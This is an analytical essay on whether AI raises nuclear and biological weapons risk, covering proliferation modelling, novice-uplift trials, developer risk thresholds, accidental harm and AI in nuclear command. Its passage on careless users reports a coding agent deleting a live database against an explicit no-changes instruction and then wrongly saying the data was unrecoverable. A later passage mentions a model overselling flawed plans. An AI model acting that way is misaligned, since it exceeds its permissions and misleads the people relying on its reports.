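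An AI adviser might also lead a state to attempt more than its engineers can manage. But unlike a set of stolen plans, it could explain why a part has a certain shape, and it could warn the state that the plans were faulty. It would ship no parts, so investigators would have no supplier to trace from one customer to the next. The state would still have to buy equipment, however, and those purchases could reveal the program.

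### A race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model to explore what happens if AI helps states hide their programmes faster than it helps others find them. They give each side a score for its capability in 2025: 20 for the proliferators and 50 for the detectors. The scores have no units and simply express the common view that detectors are well ahead. The difference between them is the relative advantage:

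relative advantage = proliferators' capability − detectors' capability = 20 − 50 = −30

The proliferators' capability then follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and levels off as it nears a ceiling of 120. The ceiling stands for physical limits that no amount of advice can remove, such as how much material a plant can process. After *t* years:

proliferators' capability = 120 / (1 + 5 × exp(−g × t))

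The growth rate *g* is 0.23 a year for slow AI progress, similar to the rate at which technologies such as 3D printing spread. It is 0.33 for medium progress, which resembles the long-run improvement of computer chips. For fast progress it is 1.19, based on an estimate that some AI abilities double every seven months.

Detection improves in jumps, because governments have tended to invest in it after a shock, such as the discovery of Iraq's programme. The detectors' capability rises by 5 points in year three and by 4 in year seven. With slow AI progress, the proliferators catch up when their capability reaches 55:

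120 / (1 + 5 × exp(−0.23 × t)) = 55, so t ≈ 6.3 years

The detectors' next jump takes them to 59, but the proliferators are already at 60 and stay ahead for the rest of the decade.

The relative advantage determines how likely the detectors are to discover an attempt:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(0.4 × relative advantage))

The chance of detection is close to 100% when the detectors are far ahead and a little over half when the two sides are level. It never falls below 10%, because even a very well-hidden programme may be discovered. The model assumes that states begin 0.05 secret attempts a year, or one every twenty years. The expected number of undetected attempts is this rate multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, summed over ten years.

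Allison and Herzog repeat the calculation for a world that invests heavily in detection. The detectors then gain 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six, and any lead they have makes detection more certain. The table shows the published results and the time the proliferators spend ahead.

| AI progress | Investment in detection | Proliferators move ahead | Years ahead, out of ten | Expected undetected attempts | Chance of at least one |
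|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Normal | After 6.3 years | 3.7 | 0.17 | 16% |
| Medium | Normal | After 4.4 years | 5.6 | 0.26 | 23% |
| Fast | Normal | After 1.1 years | 8.9 | 0.40 | 33% |
| Slow | Heavy | Never | 0 | 0.00 | 0.3% |
| Medium | Heavy | After 7.2 years | 2.8 | 0.13 | 12% |
| Fast | Heavy | After 1.4 years | 8.6 | 0.39 | 32% |

In the scenarios so far, the number of attempts stays constant. In another version, states that would otherwise have held back are tempted to try once hiding a weapons program becomes much easier than finding one, and the rate of attempts can rise to four times its original level. With slow AI progress this makes no difference, because the proliferators never get far enough ahead. With fast progress, the expected number of undetected attempts rises from 0.40 to 1.44, a 76% chance of at least one. Heavy investment in detection reduces the expected number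 to 0.90 and the chance to 59%. Allison and Herzog conclude that if AI advances this fast, governments would gain more by restricting the most dangerous technology, or by giving states less reason to want a bomb, than by improving detection alone.

### How much the model can tell us

The first three results are almost exactly 0.045 times the number of years that the proliferators spend ahead. For slow progress, 3.7 × 0.045 = 0.17. This is because the chance of detection falls steeply, from 98% to 12%, as the proliferators go from ten points behind to ten points ahead. While they are behind, hardly any attempts escape detection. Once they are ahead, about 90% do, and 90% of 0.05 is 0.045. The results therefore follow from starting scores and growth rates that Allison and Herzog chose and that nobody has measured. Heavy investment achieves so little against fast AI because it delays the proliferators'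 lead by only about four months.

The article describes the results as stable when the initial gap between the two sides changes by 20%. This is true for fast progress but not for slow progress. If the gap is 36 points instead of 30, the result for slow progress falls from 0.17 to about 0.06 or 0.10, depending on which side's starting score changes.

The printed version also contains errors. Its first formula for detection, Equation 2, has the wrong sign, so detection would become more likely as the proliferators pulled ahead. Only Equation 5, the version given above, has the sign that fits the text. For the version with extra temptation, the printed settings give about 1.34 undetected attempts with fast progress and about 0.42 with medium progress, but the article reports 1.44 and 0.36. The article also states that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk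 in the fastest cases, but by its own equations the risk would fall by only about 6%. These errors don't change the order of the scenarios, but the last one makes raising the minimum chance of detection look much more effective than it is.

The starting point is too optimistic about detection. Allison and Herzog justify their formula with the IAEA's goal of detecting about 90% of significant diversions of material, but under that formula a 30-point lead makes detection almost certain. If one attempt in ten escaped detection today and nothing changed, we should expect 0.05 undetected attempts over the next decade, which is a fairer baseline than zero for the slow scenario's 0.17.

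In other ways the model is too pessimistic. It assumes that detectors get only one chance to discover each attempt, although a real programme takes years. With a 10% chance of discovery each year, a ten-year programme would stay hidden only 35% of the time. The model also counts every undetected attempt as a success, although many states' projects have failed. But it is too optimistic in assuming that detection stops a programme. Other countries knew about North Korea's programme for years before its first test and could not stop it.

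The rate of 0.05 attempts a year assumes about ten technologically advanced countries, each with a 0.5% chance of starting a secret programme in a given year. These countries already understand how to make fissile material, so they need AI's help less than weaker states do. Allison and Herzog check the rate against four secret efforts uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Without Iraq and North Korea, whose programmes began earlier, the rate is about 0.06 a year, which is close to their figure but is based on only two cases. Allison and Herzog do not estimate how many weaker states AI would make capable. If AI added ten more countries, each as likely to try as the original ten, the expected number of undetected attempts would double in every scenario. With fast progress and normal investment in detection, the chance of at least one undetected attempt would rise from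 33% to about 55%.

Allison and Herzog present the model as a heuristic for organizing the problem, not as a forecast. Its most useful lesson, which doesn't depend on the numbers, is that waiting for a scandal is dangerous if hiding a weapons program gets steadily easier while detection improves only after a scandal.

### Can weak states absorb the technology?

Montgomery doubts that hiding will get so much easier, because new technology has to pass through four stages before it changes which states have nuclear weapons. States must get access to it, put it to use, fit it into their existing programmes, and keep the benefit after other countries respond. Each stage removes some of the effect. A state may lack the engineers to use a new tool, its weapons programme may depend on an older process, or export controls may cut off what it needs next. Earlier waves of technology did not lead to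 runaway proliferation, and Montgomery expects AI and 3D printing to have little net effect either.

Allison and Herzog answer that most earlier technologies were specialized hardware, whereas AI is a general-purpose tool that companies are improving and selling for ordinary work, so a state will already have people who know how to use it. They compare this to Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the army's drone operations.

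They are probably right about the second stage. Someone who uses AI to write software or design machine parts has already learned much of what is needed to use it in a weapons programme, and newer systems take less and less expertise to use. Their case is weaker for the third stage. A ministry can use AI to find out that two of its laboratories are duplicating each other's work, but somebody still has to close one of them, which may be hard in a badly run state if the director is related to the president.

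The two sides partly agree about the last stage. Montgomery expects other countries to respond to any new danger as they did after Iraq and Khan, by tightening controls and watching more closely. Allison and Herzog expect much the same response and build it into their model as jumps in detection. They disagree about whether it will come soon enough. Intelligence agencies had time to infiltrate Khan's network because its customers struggled for years with bad plans. If AI shortened those years, other countries would have less time to respond.

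### Why most capable states do not build the bomb

Many more states could have built nuclear weapons than have done so. Montgomery lists Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany among countries that explored the idea but went no further, and Brazil and Argentina among those that went somewhat further before stopping. Sweden's work was much more advanced than Japan's. They appear to have stopped mainly because they had no clear motive to continue, though Montgomery warns that a lack of motive is hard to study. South Africa, the only state to have given up nuclear weapons that were truly its own, had the skill to keep them.

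States seek nuclear weapons mostly out of fear of their enemies, but domestic politics and the wish for status also matter. A state with a reliable ally has less to fear, and one that has signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty risks losing trade and allies if it breaks it. It may also be attacked. Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Some governments prefer to stay close to having a bomb without building one, which gives them some of the influence of a nuclear state at much less risk. AI might make this option more attractive, since a state that could build a bomb quickly would have less need to start early.

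The states with the strongest motives to build nuclear weapons have often been among the least able to. According to research that Montgomery cites, dictatorships centred on one ruler seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments, but succeed less often because they are badly run. Amodei similarly argues that the individuals who most want to kill are seldom able to. AI would be most dangerous in the hands of such a dictator if it made up for bad government as well as a lack of engineers, but it is much better suited to doing the work of engineers.

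AI could also give states a new reason to seek nuclear weapons. At present a government can be fairly confident that its neighbour has no secret bomb programme, because the neighbour would probably be caught. If AI weakened that confidence, a government might start its own programme as a precaution, even if its neighbour had never begun one.

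## What tests show about how much AI helps unskilled people

The calculations so far rest on assumptions about how much an AI would help. Researchers have also tried to measure this, mostly in biology, where beginners can practise on harmless material and an examiner can check the result. Nobody can run such an experiment on building a nuclear bomb, so the biology results are the best public evidence of how much an AI's advice can make up for a lack of training.

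### How researchers measure uplift

The cheapest method is a knowledge test, which compares an AI's score on difficult questions with experts' scores. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems. Companies used to find such tests reassuring, because an AI that knew less than the experts was unlikely to replace one. They no longer can, now that AIs outscore experts on most of the biology tests. But high scores don't prove that there is a danger, because uplift depends on what a person manages to do with the AI's knowledge, which these tests don't measure.

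Red-teaming comes closer to a real attack. Specialists act as attackers, plan an attack with the AI's help and then judge how useful it was. When Anthropic tested its 2026 model Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialists rated its uplift on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). The biologists' median score was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. Red-teaming can cover a whole plan, including stages that would be unethical to carry out in an experiment. But the results are opinions, and an expert can only guess how much the same answers would have helped a beginner.

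A randomized trial measures uplift directly. Researchers divide people into two groups at random, give only one group an AI, and set both the same tasks. If the groups are large enough, chance differences between them even out, and any remaining gap in success is due to the AI. But such trials are slow, and companies usually have a few weeks at most between finishing a model and releasing it. METR reports that the largest laboratory trial so far cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for over a year. Four new leading models came out while it was running.

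### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes that trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 of them the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters because these might have hidden the models' ability to help. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

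Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which group had submitted each sample.

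| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| What the researchers had assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What experts and skilled forecasters had predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Hardly anyone completed the core tasks. The group with AI did slightly worse, with a success rate 0.79 times that of the other group, but the difference could easily be chance (P = 0.76). The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters and with AI more than doubling them.

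The secondary results favour AI. The group with AI had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. Its clearest advantage was in growing cells, where it succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates on that task was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended nearly every session (P = 0.025), but leaving out the others can make the groups less comparable. Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate in 21 of them.

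They also combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. By this estimate, there is an 86% chance that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

Several things limited the AI's usefulness. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image to the AI. The AI group's belief that it was helping fell between the second week and the eighth, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong supplies, so although people with AI placed their orders sooner,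 they were no more likely to order the right things. The participants' lack of manual skill can't explain those errors, and later models may well make fewer of them.

### What a trial of this size can miss

Because so few people succeeded, the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial like theirs would detect the effect only 36% of the time. If AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the trial would detect it 73% of the time. Their finding of "no significant difference" is good evidence against the huge effects that some people feared, but a doubling of the odds remains quite possible.

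A rare effect would be even harder to find. Imagine an AI that makes no difference to 99 people in every hundred but enables the hundredth to succeed. The chance that a group of 77 includes nobody of that kind is:

0.99^77 ≈ 46%

If the group did include such a person, the researchers would see one extra success, which they could not tell from luck. Yet if ten million people had the same AI, it would enable 100,000 of them to succeed. The risk of catastrophe depends far more on these unusual people than on the average novice.

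The trial also differed from real life in ways that could make the danger look smaller or larger. Participants were paid to work limited hours, while a determined group could work for years and learn to use its AI better. But participants also had a stocked laboratory and never had to hide. They did the tasks separately, with some ingredients ready-made, so even those who completed all three had not shown they could carry out a whole project alone. The result still surprised most of the experts, and METR reports that several of them lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

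### Larger gains on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the computer-based trial mentioned earlier, gave a very different result. Its 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. With AI they were 4.16 times as accurate as without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. This comparison slightly favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

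This effect was much larger than in the laboratory. A likely explanation is that a novice taking a test on a computer can get full marks by copying a correct answer from the AI, while a novice in a laboratory still has to do the experiment. Better models can't explain the difference, since both trials used mostly the same generation of AI. The AIs working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices must sometimes have rejected good answers or failed to ask for them.

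High scores are therefore weak evidence that an AI can help someone make a weapon. On one virology test, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221, but it is probably not more than twice as useful in a laboratory as a trained virologist. Some automated tests also don't measure the skill they are meant to. Anthropic intends to stop reporting one test of DNA design because it may pass designs that would not work and fail some that would.

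### Newer models and better-trained users

The laboratory trial used AI models from mid-2025, and models have improved greatly since. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during testing its November models designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Models this capable would probably make fewer of the mistakes that held people back in the DNA task. They may have improved less at teaching a beginner to handle delicate equipment. METR proposes repeating such trials about every six months, because results for one generation of models soon go out of date.

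Trials with trained biologists have found clearer gains. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates did almost twice as well on a virus-planning task with the model as with the internet alone. In its later tests of Claude Mythos Preview, similar experts scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 without it, though even the best plans were not fully workable. These trials tested only planning on paper, and there seems to be no published trial of whether AI helps trained people in a real laboratory. This is a serious gap because trained people need the least help to become dangerous.

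Trained people are also better at noticing when the AI is wrong. The specialists who tested Claude Mythos 5.1 found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that were guesses. The model tended to present optimistic plans and revise them only when someone objected. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge it caught more of the errors, while others carried them into their plans. This makes the model less useful to a novice than its knowledge would suggest.

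### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic assesses each new model against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons risk. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known types of weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new type of weapon.

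In September 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5 at the lower threshold but not the higher one, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), the capability and safety report published with a new AI. The decision was partly a precaution. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the lower threshold, and that it conservatively treats its recent models as if they do. It then adds protections such as real-time conversation filters. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of practical uplift than a successful trial would be.

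It has become harder to judge whether models meet the higher threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, it decided that the model fell short but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without its safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic had reworded the threshold earlier in 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old version was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new one requires a model to stand in for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new version looks harder to meet.

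In November 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the evidence from the model's system card. Teams of experts used the model for 16 hours to write research plans that graders thought would otherwise have taken 15 working days. For Opus 5.5 the figure was 8.4 days. But no plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often exaggerated how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic does not state what result would have changed it, and he doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden leap in ability. The doubt is reasonable, because if models improve a little each time, there may never be one test result that clearly calls for a different decision.

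### Why so little is public about nuclear tests

Developers have published far less about nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 (2025) has a section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but the test results in it are about biology. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 still grouped the four risks together. The cards for Claude Mythos Preview and the later Mythos 5.1 have sections on chemical and biological risks only, and neither of the two thresholds covers nuclear weapons. The US government has tested Claude's nuclear knowledge, which led to a filter on nuclear conversations, but the detailed results are not public.

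Secrecy law is a large part of the reason. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is in principle secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person used only public sources. Marking an AI's answers requires knowing the correct ones, and many of those are classified, so a company's staff can't do it without security clearance. An official who published the marks for each question would reveal which answers were right, and even an overall score could help an attacker choose the most useful model.

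Outsiders can therefore examine the biological evidence themselves but have to take nuclear results largely on trust. A crude radiological weapon, which scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, takes much less skill to make than a nuclear bomb, so an AI has less to add. Such a weapon would also kill far fewer people.

### What biology results can say about nuclear weapons

The laboratory trial did not test the hardest part of a nuclear project, which is getting the material for a bomb. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, which in a nuclear trial would mean giving every group enough plutonium for a bomb, so their results are relevant only to building one. Suppose AI made a terrorist group's technical work 1.4 times as likely to succeed and changed nothing else. Mueller's estimate of about one in a million would rise to 1.4 in a million, and Bunn's estimate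 of one in 18, or 5.6%, would rise to about 8%.

The figure for nuclear work could be quite different. Novices assembling DNA could have a sample checked within a day and then try again, but a group with material for only one bomb could not. AI models also have far more public information to learn from about biology than about weapons. AI would therefore probably help less with building a bomb than with growing cells. Designing a bomb, however, is largely reading and calculation, so the fourfold gain in the computer-based trial may be a better guide to how much AI would help with that.

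A weak state would have trained staff, so results with novices are weak evidence of how much it would gain from AI. One of Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5.1 comes closer to its situation. Five teams, each made up of a biologist with a doctorate and a specialist in using AI, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were experts on plant diseases. Their teams scored slightly higher on average, but graders could not reliably tell which plans came from teams with a plant expert, and the best team without one beat one of the teams that had one. A state with good engineers but nobody who knows a particular process might gain in the same way. But the exercise involved only five teams, had no comparison group without AI, and produced only written plans.

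## How careless or mistaken users could cause a catastrophe

Uplift trials measure whether people succeed at a dangerous task. But people can also do great harm without intending to, and nearly everyone who uses a capable AI will mean well. Even before AI, a few people caused harm with radioactive material out of ignorance.

### Amateurs with radioactive material

In the early 1990s David Hahn, a teenage Eagle Scout in Michigan, tried to build a breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, in his mother's potting shed. He had taught himself from textbooks and encyclopedias. According to the fact-checking site Snopes, he never achieved a self-sustaining reaction, but he began to take the device apart when his Geiger counter picked up radiation five doors away. In August 1994 police responding to a complaint that he was stealing tyres searched his car and found a locked toolbox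 that they feared was an atomic bomb. The following year a federal team dismantled the shed and removed it in 39 barrels, which cost about $60,000. Harper's Magazine (1998) reported that the area's 40,000 residents could have been at risk. Hahn later told the FBI that he had radiation poisoning, though his father said that doctors found no lasting ill effects.

An accident in Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987 was much worse. A private clinic had moved and left behind a machine for treating cancer with radioactive caesium, without telling the licensing authority. Two people looking for scrap took out the part that held the caesium, broke it open at home and sold the remains to a junkyard. The junkyard's owner saw the material glow blue in the dark, and friends and relatives came to look at it. Several families took home fragments the size of rice grains, and some people daubed the powder on their skin.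 After five days, one of the people exposed guessed why everyone was ill and took the remains to the public health department. Four people died. The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988) records that the authorities checked about 112,000 people, found 249 of them contaminated, and demolished seven houses.

Neither case came close to a nuclear explosion, because caesium can't produce one and Hahn had far too little fissile material. An AI might have prevented the deaths in Goiânia, since today a scavenger could photograph the machine, ask what it was and learn to leave it alone. Its effect on Hahn is harder to predict, because he might have accepted a warning or asked for help with the next step.

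The harm stayed local in both places because the people responsible had so little to work with. To cause a catastrophe by mistake, someone needs control over something very powerful, such as a nuclear arsenal, or something that spreads by itself, such as a germ. AI can give more people that control, and it can also take over the work in which they would have noticed their mistakes.

### Four ways to go wrong

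Some users can't check an AI's work, and a beginner may miss a tenfold error that a specialist would catch. Better models make fewer errors, but they also give users less reason to check. If an AI makes a serious mistake in one job in 100 and its user catches nine out of ten of these, one job in 1,000 goes wrong. If a newer model makes such a mistake in only one job in 500 but the user has stopped checking, twice as many jobs go wrong.

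Sometimes a user causes harm by asking for the wrong thing. Suppose an officer tells an AI to report every possible missile launch directly to commanders. If his sensors pick up 1,000 harmless events a year and the AI passes on 1% of them, the commanders will receive ten false alarms a year. A wise AI might question the order, but a merely obedient one would carry it out more thoroughly as it became more capable.

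Users may also give an AI system more power than it can be trusted with. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission, so the fault lay with both the agent and the setup that let it alter live data. The agent then told him the data could not be recovered, but he restored it. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was limited to one project. Misplaced trust is more dangerous when people are under pressure and have no time to find out that the AI is wrong.

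Lemkin could undo the damage, but some actions are irreversible, so a single serious mistake may be enough to cause a catastrophe. In 1859 the Australian landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, reportedly remarking that a few "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Similarly, a laboratory that releases an altered organism may be unable to recall it, and a company that publishes a dangerous AI model can't retrieve the copies people have downloaded.

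### The unilateralist's curse

Many people could have brought rabbits to Australia, and it took only one who thought it was a good idea. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this as an example of a general problem. Suppose several groups all want what is best for everyone, and each can take a step that affects all of them. If the step is harmful, most groups will probably see this and hold back. But the group that most underestimates the harm will go ahead, and the others can't stop it.

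If each of *N* groups has a chance *p* of wrongly judging the step safe, and their errors are independent, then:

chance that at least one group goes ahead = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With ten groups and a 5% chance of error, this is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

| Groups able to take the step | Each has a 5% chance of error | Each has a 0.5% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
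| 100 | 99% | 39% |

In the 5% column, each group is equally careful no matter how many groups there are. If AI made ten times as many groups able to take a dangerous step, each group would have to become about ten times less likely to misjudge it to keep the overall risk the same. AI may well improve people's judgement as well as their abilities, but it would be a coincidence if it improved both at the same rate.

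Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg borrow the idea from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. In one of their examples from nuclear history, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction. He decided to tell nobody, and others may have done the same. When war broke out, he came to believe that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told colleagues. Bostrom and his coauthors say this started the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. They say it may be too soon to judge whether he was wrong to speak.

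A group that knows about the curse can allow for it. Before acting, it should ask why nobody else has, and treat their restraint as evidence that its own estimate is too hopeful. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious groups should be in a simple model where an action's true value and each group's error both vary by about one unit around zero. If only one group can act, it should do so when its estimate is above zero. If two groups can, each should act only when its estimate is at least 0.54, and if four can, only when it is at least 1.

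Groups can also agree to decide together. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety guidelines the following February. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards action. But such rules work only if the groups know they are in this situation, and an amateur with an AI may not.

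Two replies on the forum LessWrong dispute how much the curse matters. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to treating it as a flaw in collective action that affects all agents, however they reason. The objection is right, as the thresholds above show, but careless users are the people who won't make the adjustment. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without wide consent. Its best support comes from cases such as Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues would presumably have opposed the leak. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case too, and answer that independent action may have done good in the past because people were otherwise too deferential. A society can tolerate many mistaken dissidents for the sake of a few who are right, provided it survives all the mistakes, so the case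 for acting alone is much weaker when one error could kill millions.

### When everyone asks the same AI

The formula assumes that each group errs independently of the others. This assumption fails if the groups were all trained in the same way, read the same flawed study or consulted the same AI.

Suppose ten groups ask one AI whether a step is safe, all follow its advice, and it wrongly approves a dangerous step 5% of the time. The chance that any group goes ahead with a dangerous step is then 5%, compared with about 40% if each group judged independently with the same error rate. Sharing an adviser therefore makes everyone safer when a single release is enough to cause a disaster, as long as the AI is about as reliable as the groups would have been. But when the AI is wrong, all ten groups go ahead and none is left to object.

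Shared errors are much more harmful where safety depends on a second opinion. If three independent reviewers must all approve an experiment, and each has a 5% chance of missing a fatal flaw, the chance that all three miss it is:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000

If the three reviewers rely on the same AI, the chance is 1 in 20, which is 400 times higher. The paperwork would look the same in both cases, with three signatures. People who design such reviews should therefore ensure that at least one reviewer uses either no AI or one very different from the others'.

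### Advice in a nuclear crisis

Most careless users lack the power to cause a catastrophe, but the leader of a nuclear-armed state could start a nuclear war with one mistaken order. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide on a launch. He is more concerned about what the leader would know when deciding. He imagines an automated system that takes in data from satellites and radars and gives the leader a confident recommendation. The leader still makes the decision, but has no other information to judge the advice against. People also tend to defer too readily to a computer's conclusions, which is known as automation bias.

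In November 1979, an operational American warning computer falsely reported a Soviet attack after someone loaded a training tape into it. A realistic tape supplies all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so Lin thinks an AI combining that data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real. Only someone who checked information beyond the sensor data could tell that it was not.

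Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, is less worried about false alarms. In a paper included in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), he notes that American warning systems are already highly automated and judges that AI would add only modestly to the risk. AI could also use other evidence, such as intelligence on whether the enemy's forces are ready for war, which might have cast doubt on the tape in 1979. Lin and Long disagree partly because Lin considers an AI that receives only sensor data, while Long considers one that also receives evidence that could contradict that data.

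Long is more cautious about AI as an adviser. American presidents have a binder of reference material, called the "Black Book", to help them decide quickly. Putting it on a tablet would change little. The tablet could then link to other databases, predict what the president wanted to know, and finally recommend a course of action with arguments for and against. A president could end up with an AI adviser this way without anyone having decided that it was a good idea. Each addition might seem reasonable, but Long thinks each probably increases the risk.

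AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that people should worry about human error starting a nuclear war, rather than AI. A leader could misread an opponent, overrate new weapons or have too little time to think. In one widely reported study, language models playing out international crises turned to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. The article replies that real leaders would neither hand over such a decision nor blindly follow a machine's advice, because politicians are confident in their own judgement. Dictators are even less willing to share power. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

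This is persuasive about handing over the decision, but less so about automation bias. A very confident leader may still rely on a briefing whose facts an AI selected, without knowing it. The Soviet Union is also an exception to the argument about dictators. It built Perimetr, a semi-automated system that would enable a launch without further orders from the leadership, once someone had switched it on and certain conditions were met. Long explains that Soviet leaders had no clear line of succession and did not trust their generals. A similar ruler today might prefer an AI copy of himself to a human successor.

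Time pressure makes all these errors more likely. According to AI Frontiers, leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to confirm an attack and choose a response, but new manoeuvring missiles that avoid detection for longer could leave them less than ten. Officers who needed twelve minutes to expose a false alarm would then run out of time. People in a hurry also tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, many of the most dangerous options came up in the early days, and President Kennedy's advisers had time to discard them. A speaker at the Federation of American Scientists meeting said that the slowness of human diplomacy can itself calm a crisis.

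How much time a leader needs also depends on the country's weapons. A government whose missiles would be destroyed on the ground may feel it must launch before it is sure an attack is real, while one that could retaliate after an attack can wait. Lin therefore argues that we can't judge the danger of AI in a warning system without knowing which weapons the system is used with.

### Keeping humans in control

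On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the United Nations' first resolution on AI in nuclear command. It demands that humans keep control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons and transmit the orders. Its concerns include automation bias and shorter response times, and it urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves.

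According to the United Nations, 118 states voted for the resolution, nine voted against it and 44 abstained. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding, so the opposition of nuclear-armed states matters more than the size of the majority. Britain and France had already promised to keep humans in control, as the resolution acknowledges, so a vote against it doesn't show that a state wants machines to launch missiles. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation opposed a broader resolution on military AI because it feared "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology.

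The resolution usefully covers more than the final decision. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep that promise while an AI did all the detection and assessment of an attack, which is the stage where the 1979 error arose. But Lin doubts that anyone could verify a wider agreement. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but inspectors can't tell what a computer does without seeing the code it runs, and a government could easily disguise its purpose.

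### Where AI could prevent mistakes

AI could also prevent some accidents. Long thinks machine analysis of satellite pictures may reduce errors like the mistaken American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. He suggests AI might also help prevent mishandling of weapons, such as the US Air Force's errors in 2007. Lin proposes using AI to help watch for signs that people with access to nuclear weapons have become unreliable, with humans reviewing whatever it flags.

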